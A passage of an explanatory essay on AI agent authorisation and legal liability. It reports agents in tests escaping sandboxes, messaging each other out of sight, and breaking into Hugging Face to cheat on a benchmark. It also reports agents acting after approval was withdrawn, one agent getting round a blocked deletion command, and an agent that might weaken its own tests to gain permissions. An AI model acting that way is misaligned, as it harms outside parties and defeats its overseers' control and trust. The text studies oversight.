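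The extra checks added less than a thousandth of a second on average to a process that took about a twentieth of a second. Choosing the right conditions is harder. The system may allow an act that the owner would have wanted to stop if the policy leaves out a relevant fact, and it blocks harmless acts if the policy includes an irrelevant one. In one set of tests, each approval applied to a whole customer-service ticket, so the system refused some changes because someone had edited a part of the ticket that the agent had not read.

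### What agents do when an approval disappears

Santos-Grueiro tested whether AI agents notice for themselves that an approval has lapsed. Five language models were given 18 office and software tasks and told to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or altered one of the facts behind it. Some agents received no signal, some received a notice, and others could look up the current status.

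The table shows how often each model completed the task without valid authority, out of 36 attempts per condition. Anthropic's filter against cybersecurity misuse blocked many of Fable's requests, so Fable's figures cover only the attempts that went ahead.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
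| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |

The first column makes the agents look more at fault than they were, because they had no way to detect 22 of the 36 changes. They could have found the other 14 by rereading the records, but GPT went ahead without authority in eight of those cases and Sonnet in nine.

Notices worked very well for the three strongest models. Most of Qwen's failures with notices occurred because it prepared and made the change in the same step, before the notice could arrive. Making the status available helped much less, because most models seldom checked it. GPT checked after the change in 34 of 36 attempts and Sonnet in only 12. It therefore seems better to notify agents of a withdrawal than to rely on them to check for one.

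These tasks were artificial, and each model tried each one only once per condition. Even a perfectly attentive agent cannot respond to an approval withdrawn after its last check, so the service that performs the act also has to check that the approval still stands.

Ordinary measures of success can miss the problem. Santos-Grueiro adapted three tasks from τ-bench, a standard test of customer-service agents, so that the approval disappeared just before the agent changed the customer's account. Four of the five models made the change every time. The benchmark gave them full marks because it checks only whether the database ends up correct.

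Blocking an unapproved action does not have to waste the agent's work. In another experiment, GPT, Fable and Sonnet fixed bugs in a program and then tried to release it to the public after the owner had silently withdrawn approval. The agents released it publicly in all 12 attempts when the release service did not check the approval. When the service did check, it blocked every public release, and in 11 of the 12 attempts the agent instead released the program to a separate test site, which the instructions allowed and which had its own approval.

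If an agent acts on a withdrawn approval because it received no notice and the service did not check, it seems unfair to blame the agent's user, especially if the user was the one who withdrew it. The company that runs the service could easily have checked. It is much like a hospital that knows about unwanted shocks but assigns nobody to ask about them.

### When the agent has changed

Commit-time authorisation mostly concerns changes to the approval or the facts. An agent can also change after someone approves it, by saving new instructions in its memory, acquiring tools or running on a different model. In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) ask when the old approval should still apply.

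In this model, the user fixes three things at the start. The ceiling, B, is the set of all effects the agent may ever have under the approval. The active authority, P, is the part of B that the agent may use at first. The transition envelope is a list of the kinds of change that leave the approval in force. If any other kind of change occurs, a monitor outside the agent's control suspends the approval, even if the agent's next action would be within B.

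The active authority can grow or shrink as the work proceeds. The system proposes a new set of permissions, and the monitor keeps only those that are also in B:

P = P_proposed ∩ B

The symbol ∩ means the overlap between two sets. The agent can give up permissions freely, but it can gain them only by meeting a condition the user set in advance, such as passing a test. Only a new approval from the user can raise B, however well the agent performs.

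Zhang and Zhang prove that the agent's effects then stay within the ceiling. For an action a that the agent takes in state S, the proof is a chain:

Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a) ⊆ P ⊆ B

Here ⊆ means that everything in the left-hand set is also in the right-hand set. Eff(S, a) is the set of the action's actual effects, and Req(a) is the set of effects the monitor identifies. The first link is an assumption that the monitor identifies every effect. The second holds because the monitor allows an action only if everything in Req(a) is within P. The third holds because the monitor has already removed from P anything outside B. If every relevant action passes through the monitor, and the agent cannot give a helper program more authority than B allows, no effect can fall outside B.

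The first link, between a command and the monitor's record of it, is the weakest. If a monitor had recorded Grigorev's "terraform destroy" as "delete the duplicates", it would have approved the command, and the proof would not have applied. A monitor that only recognises forbidden commands has a similar weakness. Grigorev told Rootly about a post describing an agent that could not use one deletion command and so wrote a short program that did the same thing.

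Zhang and Zhang list six classes of change that could make an approval out of date. The classes overlap, and a change in one does not always require a new approval.

| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Control state | The agent runs on a new model or saves a new rule in its memory |
| Capability | It gains a tool, a password or access to the internet |
| Delegation | It passes work to another agent |
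| Task or phase | It moves from drafting a message to sending it |
| Trust context | Text from a website becomes a lasting instruction |
| Enforcement | Someone weakens the monitor, the logs or the approval rules |

The first class covers the manager's vendor, which replaced the model behind the payment software on Wednesday. The manager could have excluded model changes from the envelope, so that the monitor would have suspended the payment. That works only if the monitor learns of the replacement, which may depend on the vendor reporting it.

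### From testing to deployment

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix some failing tests. The ceiling is B = {edit, test, push}, where "push" means sending the code to colleagues for review. At first the agent may only edit and test. It gains permission to push once a separate server that it does not control confirms that the tests pass. The envelope lets the agent move between editing, testing and review, but not add tools or start deploying the code to customers.

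| Event | Result |
|---|---|
| The server confirms that the tests pass, and the system proposes {edit, test, push} | The agent may now push |
| The system proposes {edit, test, push, deploy} | The monitor removes "deploy", because it is not in B |
| The agent adds a testing tool that sends results to an outside company | The monitor suspends the approval |
| Colleagues accept the code, and the task moves on to deployment | The monitor suspends the approval, even for editing |

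In the last row, the agent has the same model, memory and tools as it had during testing, and editing is still within B. But a mistake that colleagues would have caught during review could now reach customers, a risk the developer did not consider when approving the agent to fix tests. A system that looked only for changes in the agent would miss this problem. The agent needs a new approval to continue. Similarly, the American directive on autonomous weapons requires a drone to stop or seek further instructions at the edge of its area.

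The separate server matters because an agent that ran the tests itself might weaken them until they passed and so gain permission to push. The ceiling would still hold, but the developer could not count on any tighter limit. Zhang and Zhang therefore recommend that the most dangerous permissions depend on something the agent cannot control, such as an independent test or a person's signature.

They also warn that an agent's active authority tends to grow to the ceiling, because the agent has no reason to give up permissions it has earned. They suggest removing any permission the agent has not used for some time. This would reduce accidents, although the agent could usually earn the permission again.

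Zhang and Zhang have not tested the model on working systems, so nobody knows how often it would interrupt harmless work. Users also have to choose the ceiling. The agent keeps stopping to ask if they set it low, but the proof guarantees very little if they set it high enough to avoid those interruptions.

### A change of mind that nobody records

Suppose instead that on Monday the developer approves a release for Friday, but on Wednesday decides that the new feature is a bad idea and tells nobody. As with the manager who forgot to cancel the payment, the approval is still valid on Friday, so every check succeeds and the agent releases a feature that the developer no longer wants.

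Neither method aims to prevent this. Zhang and Zhang say they do not try to infer wishes that users have not stated, and Santos-Grueiro's guarantee covers only facts the policy mentions. Signed payment mandates have the same limit. All these systems can detect a withdrawn or exceeded approval, but they cannot establish whether the authoriser still endorses the act.

Bucci and colleagues propose recording whether the person who gave an approval can still change or cancel it, which they say current standards do not do. This would help if the developer had died or lost access to the system. But the check would also pass if the developer could still cancel the release but had forgotten to.

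If someone changes their mind about an approval without recording it, the only way to find out is to ask, and often nobody is available. According to teaching slides from UT Austin, scheduled jobs and other unattended programs include an approval step only if someone has built one in. A developer can add one before a release, but it protects them only if they read the prompt.

### Approvals given without reading

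Claude Code originally asked users for approval before running most commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. A better test is whether people notice a dangerous command. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

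The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that the requests achieved little, because it wanted to replace most of them with an automatic check. Still, the decline during the session fits what happens to people who supervise machines that rarely fail, such as the safety driver in Tempe.

By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule letting it run some kinds of command without asking, and most of these rules were so broad that they allowed almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off. These are standing authorisations, and a user may give one to avoid an interruption without considering what it will allow later.

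Asking questions is less useful if people ignore them. The rule for when to ask the charity donor assumed that the donor would consider the question properly. If the donor were as inattentive as the testers, asking would reduce the expected loss by only about €2.70 instead of €20, which is less than the €5 burden of the question. Asking more often could reduce the benefit further by making the donor even less attentive.

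Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, uses another AI model to review the agent's commands. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with testers. In August 2026 the company made it the default for most Claude Code users outside large businesses. If the reviewer blocks three commands in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. The attraction, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, is that users can start a long task and leave.

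Anthropic examined sessions from real use that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

The automatic reviewer also misjudges the scope of approvals. In March it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as already approved. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" proposed changes without intending to let it overwrite the project's history. In other cases the reviewer treated one earlier approval as permission for a similar action. The same mistake is behind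 most of the 17 advisories, but here a model made it while interpreting ordinary language.

If the reviewer wrongly allows a command, it is hard to say that the user approved it. The user approved the goal and chose to rely on the reviewer, while Anthropic decided how the reviewer should interpret the user's words. The company warns that the system can fail and recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves. A user who ignores that warning seems partly to blame, but the company's design choices still matter.

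Asking users for approval less often, but with better questions, seems more promising than asking more often. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans they were shown, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections were probably about taste rather than safety, but the higher rate suggests that people read plans. A plan also describes the intended result, which is easier to judge than a command. The best times to ask are probably when the work enters a new phase and before any irreversible action.

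Grigorev has gone further and no longer lets agents run Terraform commands at all. He reads each plan and runs the commands himself. This is practical for one person who seldom changes the system, but it gives up the benefit of leaving an agent to work alone. He also protected the database against deletion and now keeps backups that Terraform cannot reach.

Those protections work even if he approves something without reading it, and so does a delay. Grigorev discovered within the hour that the platform was down, so a 48-hour delay like Railway's would have let him undo the deletion. Designers can't always add a delay, because an email is useful only if it arrives and a supplier may need the money today. For those acts, somebody has to read the approval request before answering it, and people are more likely to read requests when they get fewer of them.

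## AI agents under test that broke into outside systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had told the agents to attack software, but only inside the test. Hugging Face had no part in the test and had not authorised the agents to do anything, whereas a coding agent that exceeds its authorisation by deleting the wrong database usually harms the person who authorised it.

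OpenAI tested how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that staff deliberately ran the test without the safeguards that stop released models from attempting some of these attacks. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and could use the internet only to install certain software.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account. The agents found ways to reach the wider internet and leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had intended them to work separately. From 10 July they entered Hugging Face's systems, ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data and credentials. An unreleased research model did most of this, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also copied private test data into a public dataset.

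The agents were mostly trying to cheat. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages during the incident. Agents that were stuck looked for answers on other companies' systems. Many already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed that the scoring would also check how they had found it, so breaking into Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

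Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without naming a culprit. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the agents had reached internal datasets and credentials, and that the effect on customers was unclear. UC Today's *OpenAI, Now Anthropic* reported that Hugging Face had fixed the weaknesses and rebuilt the affected systems, but was still investigating whether the attack had harmed customers or partners. OpenAI later said that four services had been compromised.

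OpenAI wrote that "this incident should never have occurred", but it has not accepted that it broke the law. It admitted that one of its teams had noticed the agents' messages and forbidden internet access in late May, but that the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July had not understood how significant these were. The company has since extended its monitoring, set clearer rules about who can stop a test and put its largest planned training run of this kind on hold.

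### Other tests that reached real companies

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic found that six of 141,006 test runs had affected outside organisations, in three incidents, the earliest in April (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic had told its model, Claude, that it was in a simulation with no internet access. This was untrue because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner.

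CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* identifies the partner that ran the test environment as Irregular. In one incident, harmful code that Claude had written ran on 15 real systems, including one at a cybersecurity company, and Claude then entered more of that company's systems (Open Magazine's *CLAUDE FOUND THE INTERNET*).

OpenAI describes a later test of GPT-5.6 Sol by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, in which the agents had open internet access. The institute had authorised them to attack only certain simulated networks, but had not told them explicitly how they could use the internet. The model took two actions that nobody had approved. In September, Google said that a Gemini model had accessed three real companies' systems during a security test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The model had guessed credentials that it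 believed were within the scope of the test.

| Test | Who ran it | What went wrong with the authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models, July | OpenAI | Agents went beyond limits that some of them recognised |
| Claude, from April | Anthropic, with Irregular | Claude received false information about where it was |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | UK AI Security Institute | The instructions did not explain how agents could use the internet |
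| Gemini | Google | The model misjudged which systems were part of the test |

These differences affect who is to blame. Companies often hire people to find weaknesses in their systems by attacking them. If a client tells such a tester that everything on a network is a copy, and the tester damages a real company's computers, most of the blame belongs to the client. Anthropic and Irregular were in roughly the client's position.

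OpenAI's agents had less of an excuse, to the extent that software can have one. The company published extracts from the reasoning its models write before they act. In one, an agent noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and outside what the user had asked for. An agent that had paused over a similar doubt carried on after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as authorisation. But an agent cannot give another agent authority it does not have, and OpenAI had no right to permit an attack on Hugging Face either. Other agents read the same messages and refused to take part, so it was possible to recognise the limits of the task.

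### The European Commission's inquiries

Under the EU's AI Act, companies that develop the most powerful models must assess the dangers those models create and take steps to limit them. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the Commission's AI Office documents about the incidents, but the office judged them insufficient. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the office then sent both companies formal requests for information about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models.

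In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a spokesperson saying the Commission had so far only sent the requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

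The companies may argue that the Act does not apply, because it excludes research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Barry Scannell, a lawyer quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), thinks this exclusion clearly covers the incidents. He says it is a stretch to claim that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes during development.

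An unnamed Commission official interpreted the Act differently, telling Euronews that the Commission will not enforce it during testing but that it becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU.

The comparison is appealing, but it would treat companies that took the same risk differently. If two companies ran the same careless test and only one company's agents got out, the Act would apply only to that company on the official's interpretation. The California court in *Ceballos* rejected a similar rule for spring guns, partly because an owner's guilt would have depended on who happened to open the door.

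The Commission has a better argument based on duties that apply before an agent escapes. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, agrees that testing before a model goes into use arguably falls outside the Act. But if the Act covers a model, its developer must assess and reduce the most serious risks throughout the model's life, including during development. A developer could then be at fault for a careless test even if no agent escaped.

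It is easier to argue that the Act covers GPT-5.6 Sol, at least if OpenAI had already released it in the EU when the tests took place. The argument is harder to make for the research model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI never intended to release it. According to the law firm Weil, the Act generally does not cover models that a company uses only internally, unless they are essential to a product or service or affect individuals' rights. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that unreleased models are outside the Act's scope.

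The timing may also help the companies, because the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. The duties themselves, however, had applied since August 2025.

### Who could be liable when nobody ordered the attack

American authorities are also investigating. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, demanded documents from both companies in October. A coalition of 15 states has demanded an explanation from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Compensation is a separate matter and depends mostly on older law.

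In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI developed the model, deployed it and was its only user, so it is clear which company to sue. Responsibility is easier to dispute when several organisations share these roles. In the British test, OpenAI had built the model, but the AI Security Institute chose the instructions and allowed the internet access. A similar dispute could arise if a business asks an agent to check its website for weaknesses and the agent attacks the company hosting the site. The business might be at fault for setting no limits, the firm that supplied the agent for removing a safeguard, or the developer for hiding the model's tendency to ignore limits.

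Negligence is the most obvious claim. OpenAI's own account would help Hugging Face show that OpenAI breached its duty of care. OpenAI already used software to monitor its models' written reasoning elsewhere, but had not applied it to these tests. It found that the current version of that software would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

The type of loss could be a bigger obstacle. Common-law claimants often cannot recover purely financial losses in negligence, and much of the cost of a cyberattack is staff time, lost business and rebuilding. A court might treat damaged data or servers as property.

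A product liability claim would not require proof of carelessness, but the research model is hard to call a product because it was an internal experiment that OpenAI had not sold or supplied to anyone. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, but it applies only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it compensates individuals, not companies such as Hugging Face.

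If human testers employed by OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face to improve their results, OpenAI might well have had to pay damages under the rule that makes employers liable for their employees' wrongs. That rule does not directly apply to software, because software is not a person and cannot commit a wrong. Legislators could create a similar rule for AI agents. It would give companies a reason to run fewer dangerous tests and to make their tests safer, but it would also make them pay for accidents that no reasonable precaution could have prevented.

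### What the staff knew

Computer-misuse laws prohibit entering another company's servers without permission, but they are hard to apply to OpenAI's staff because they usually require a guilty state of mind. The federal law that Amazon invoked against Perplexity, for example, covers intentional access. OpenAI's staff intended the agents to attack something, but not Hugging Face.

On 29 September the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI under California's computer-crime law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the complaint accuses the company of knowingly accessing Hugging Face's computers without permission, or causing someone to access them. Lotz's *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes LASST as saying that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents".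 OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

The word "knowingly" is likely to be hard to apply. One team knew in late May that agents were reaching the internet when they should not have been. Other people dealt with the security problem in July, closed the gaps they had found and allowed the tests to resume. A court would have to decide whether the company knew something when different employees each knew only part of it. Even the first team knew only that agents had reached the internet, not that they would break into Hugging Face.

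The agents' written reasoning described the attack as probably unauthorised while it was under way, but no employee was reading that record. Here it matters whether such a record counts as the company's knowledge, a question that was hypothetical in the case of the underpriced laptops. If it does not count, a company could avoid knowing about its agents' misconduct by not monitoring them. If it does, OpenAI "knew" something that no human there had thought. A sensible compromise would be to hold a company responsible for what it would have learned from monitoring it could easily have done. However, that is a negligence standard and would not satisfy a law that requires actual knowledge.

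The majority in *Quoine* suggested that they would also have found knowledge, and held a trader responsible, if the trader had learned of a fault on the exchange and left a program running to profit from it. Similarly, staff who discovered that agents were attacking outsiders and let the test continue for the sake of the results would have the necessary state of mind. OpenAI's account does not describe staff doing this. According to that account, the company began stopping the tests on 19 July, when it detected suspicious activity in its own systems, and connected that activity to Hugging Face the next day.

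### What the staff could have foreseen

Negligence requires foreseeable harm but not actual knowledge. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI found out about the attack only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI says that its own security alert led to the discovery and that it then notified Hugging Face.

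OpenAI can reply that it had tested the sandbox and that the agents escaped by combining weaknesses nobody knew about. Both descriptions may be accurate. Nobody could have predicted the route or the victim, but it was much easier to predict that agents with their safeguards removed and instructions to attack software might attack something outside the test. Courts in negligence cases generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events. That approach favours Bonta, and it matches the looser of the two philosophical views on foresight, under which a general belief that someone might come to harm is enough for blame.

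The warnings strengthen the case. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to them in August. OpenAI accepts that some early signals should have led to a faster response, though it adds that this is clear in hindsight. That caution is fair, since a signal that looks obvious now may have been one of hundreds in May.

The number of tests also affects what a company should expect. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 amount to about one in 23,500, which sounds negligible. If every run had that chance of reaching a real organisation, independently of the others, the chance of at least one such run would be 1 − (1 − 1/23,500)^n for n runs:

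| Number of runs | Chance that at least one reaches a real organisation |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4% |
| 10,000 | 35% |
| 100,000 | 99% |

The runs were not independent, because four of the six affected the same organisation and they shared a mistake in the setup. So the true chance of at least one incident is probably lower than the table shows. But a company that runs hundreds of thousands of tests cannot treat a very rare failure as unforeseeable.

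Any company that runs a similar test now will find it harder to claim that a break-in surprised it. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson says the lawsuit singles out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This may be a reasonable complaint about fairness, but it is a risky argument in court because a careful company should have prepared for a problem that the whole industry has identified.

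### California's ban on blaming the machine

LASST also relies on AB 316, a Californian law that took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant. They may not argue in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

AB 316 matters most for causation. A person who carelessly leaves a gate open may escape liability if a vandal enters and smashes a window, because courts sometimes treat another person's deliberate act as breaking the link between the carelessness and the damage. Without AB 316, OpenAI might have tried to argue that its agents' actions broke the link in the same way. The law bars that argument, and so in effect treats the agents' actions as part of OpenAI's own conduct. Rules of attribution for contracts made by software have a similar effect.

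AB 316 does not by itself make anyone liable. Defendants can still dispute causation on other grounds, and argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that other people were at fault. If Hugging Face sued for negligence in California, AB 316 would help with only part of its case.

| What Hugging Face would have to prove | Does AB 316 help? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI failed to take reasonable care | No |
| That failure caused the break-in | Yes, because OpenAI could not blame the agents' independence |
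| Harm of this kind was foreseeable | No |
| The law compensates the kind of loss it suffered | No |

The third row could weaken the ban considerably. A defendant barred from saying "the AI did it on its own" may still say "nobody could have foreseen that the AI would do it", and the evidence for both claims would be much the same. Courts will have to decide how much of the old defence to allow in this form. The ban would still have some effect, because the second claim excuses only a company that had no good reason to expect trouble, while the first, if accepted, would excuse even a company that had expected it.

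AB 316 also does not relieve LASST of proving the knowledge that the computer-crime law requires. When OpenAI says that it did not know of the attack, it is denying that it had this knowledge, not blaming the machine. Because the agents broke into Hugging Face's computers rather than LASST's, LASST may also have to show that the incident harmed it in a way that entitles it to sue.

Bonta's suit avoids some of these problems. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and that its practices are a public nuisance, a legal wrong that endangers the community at large. He wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices. A nuisance claim targets the keeping of a dangerous thing, so it depends less on what the owner wanted when it did damage. Connecticut prosecutors also used nuisance law against James Moore, the blacksmith who tied strings to loaded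 guns, though his guns had not hurt anyone. Moore won because the jury had not found that his guns endangered people on the road, whereas OpenAI's agents have already reached an outsider's systems. Bonta must still persuade a court that a way of testing software can be a nuisance.

### Whether existing law is enough

The case for relying on existing law is strongest when one company builds, runs and supervises the agents. Such a company can already be liable in negligence for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care, and AB 316 bars it from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The facts known so far also include missed warnings, absent monitoring and a misconfigured test. These incidents are therefore poor examples of the responsibility gap that philosophers describe for autonomous weapons, in which everyone behaves reasonably and nobody is to blame.

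Others think the law has fallen behind. Scannell says the drafters of the AI Act never imagined agents escaping during tests. Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Soares that current safeguards against AI threats are "entirely inadequate". Hobbs is talking about prevention more than compensation, but a company that expects to pay for an escape has more reason to prevent one.

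Existing law seems adequate for identifying a defendant in these cases but much less so for proving the claim. The EU's AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped with proof by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and sometimes presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so each country's own law still governs claims based on fault.

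Hugging Face has unusually good evidence because OpenAI published a detailed account that included the agents' reasoning and several of OpenAI's mistakes. Victims of a more secretive company might never learn whose agent had attacked them. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the AI Act required OpenAI to report this incident, but that companies may not have to report future ones. A duty to report every escape, including those from tests of unreleased models, would help victims more than another rule about whom to blame.
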